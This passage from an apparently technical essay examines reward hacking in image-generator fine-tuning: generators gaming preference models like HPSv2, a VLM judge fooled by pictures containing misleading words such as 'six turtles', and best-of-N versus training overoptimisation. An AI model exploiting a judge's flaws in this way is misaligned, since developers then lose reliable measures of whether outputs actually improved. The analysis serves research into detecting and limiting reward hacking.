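The explanation for this success is less convincing. Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Four pictures in a clear order have win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which give exactly the same advantages as before, however small the real differences are. A more direct fix is to leave out the division. In GARDO's experiments on GenEval without a penalty, this raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the original 9.70. The comparison in *Pref-GRPO* also used one model to compare pairs and a different one to give single scores, so a more reliable judge could account for much of the gain.

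In the same experiments, other scores did not detect the hacking. After training on HPSv2, the model produced oversaturated pictures but scored higher than the original model on ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, none of which it had trained on. Preference models can share biases, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the pictures have improved.

### Can a search exploit the same reward?

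A faulty reward can also mislead a search. Suppose a judge accepts every correct picture and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model succeeds 16% of the time, about 5% of the accepted pictures are wrong. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, 91% are wrong, so a method that selects an accepted picture will usually select a wrong one. Small flaws in a reward therefore do the most damage on goals that the model rarely meets, which are also the goals that make training attractive.

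Best-of-N does limit how often a flaw can appear, since it makes no picture more than N times as likely. If one picture in 10,000 contains misleading writing, best-of-16 delivers such a picture at most 16 times in 10,000, while training could make it the usual result. Best-of-N also stays within a fixed KL divergence of the original model,

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.6 for N = 96. Training has no such ceiling unless the developer imposes one. Still, the limit does not remove the problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and found that best-of-N, like reinforcement learning, could keep raising a smaller model's score after the large model's score had begun to fall.

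In tests of image generators by Ma's group, best-of-N did little harm, while searches that altered the noise or the text vectors sometimes ruined the images. Best-of-N therefore seems safer mainly because it stays close to the original model, not because the weights are fixed.

Prompt search has no cap like the one on best-of-N. A program searching for prompts whose images score well with LLaVA might well find "a poster with the words six turtles". Promptist's style phrases were a milder example of this kind of trick. Such tricks are at least easy to spot in a written prompt.

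### The judge needs a prompt too

Black and colleagues suggest that any question to a vision-language model could define a reward, even for goals that are hard to specify. They asked LLaVA a general question that did not mention counting or ignoring writing. A developer who had seen the turtles could ask how many animals are visible and add that text in the picture does not count. But revising the question this way is the same trial and error that makes prompting slow. If someone cannot say what makes a picture restful, asking a judge whether it is restful only passes that difficulty to the judge.

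UniGenBench shows that a careful judgement can need a lot of wording. Each of its 600 prompts comes with one to five points to check and a description of what each point means for that prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the prompts and descriptions, then marks each point as met or not and gives a reason.

Instructing a judge still has some advantages over instructing a generator. The judge only has to recognise four giraffes, which may be easier than drawing them. A developer can check the judge's answers on a few hundred labelled pictures before training begins, and one set of instructions can serve thousands of prompts. But a check on ordinary pictures can overestimate the judge's accuracy, because training gradually shifts the generator towards pictures that the judge gets wrong, so the developer has to repeat the check on pictures from the trained generator.

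Rewards computed by a formula avoid this problem. A reward based on file size, for example, needs no judge or wording, but it needs a second condition to keep the animal in the picture.

### Goals that people recognise but cannot describe

The best reply on behalf of rewards is that people can compare pictures without explaining their choice. The hiker in the example by Wen's group could not describe the icon but could pick it out. A reward model turns such choices into a score r, commonly by fitting

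P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If picture A scores one point higher than picture B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Nobody has to list the features that matter, so the score can reflect preferences that the model's creators could not have put into a prompt.

Words still influence such data. Clark and colleagues note that the raters for HPSv2 were told to consider how well each picture matched its prompt. PickScore's data are closer to people's own taste, because they come from a web app where people compared pictures for prompts they had written themselves.

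Preference data are also incomplete. According to *GARDO*, a learned preference model is accurate only for pictures like those it was trained on, and fine-tuning can lead a generator to produce pictures unlike them. A choice between two portraits does not show whether a hundred portraits should differ from each other. Raters could compare sets of pictures, but the standard scores do not use such data. Pooled choices also reflect average taste, which may differ from the user's.

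A developer can repair some of these gaps by collecting new comparisons of the trained model's pictures, where the reward model is least reliable, and retraining the reward model on them. Clark's group regards fast fine-tuning as useful because it quickly exposes the flaws in a reward. People can also repair a prompt by looking at the pictures and rewording it, but a reward model can learn from examples that nobody has managed to explain.

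This is a reason to learn a goal from comparisons, but not necessarily to change the weights. Wen's group used the hiker's choices to write a prompt, and Kim's group used a model of each user's taste to guide a search for prompts.

An experiment could separate how a goal is stated from how it is pursued. The goals could be an exact count, an individual's taste and a mood such as "restful". Researchers would give people equal time to write a prompt, instruct a judge or compare pairs of pictures. The judge and a reward learned from the comparisons would then each guide a prompt search, best-of-N and a training run. People who had not taken part would rate the resulting pictures, both singly and in sets, without knowing which method produced them. They would also rate pictures for unrelated prompts, such as requests for simple drawings.

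If the handwritten prompts gave the best results for a goal, a reward would not be the better way to state that goal. If comparisons gave the best results but prompt search did just as well with them as training did, the benefit would come from the comparisons rather than from changing the weights. The researchers should also plot the human ratings against the reward as each method runs, because the reward can be trusted only up to the point where the ratings start to fall.
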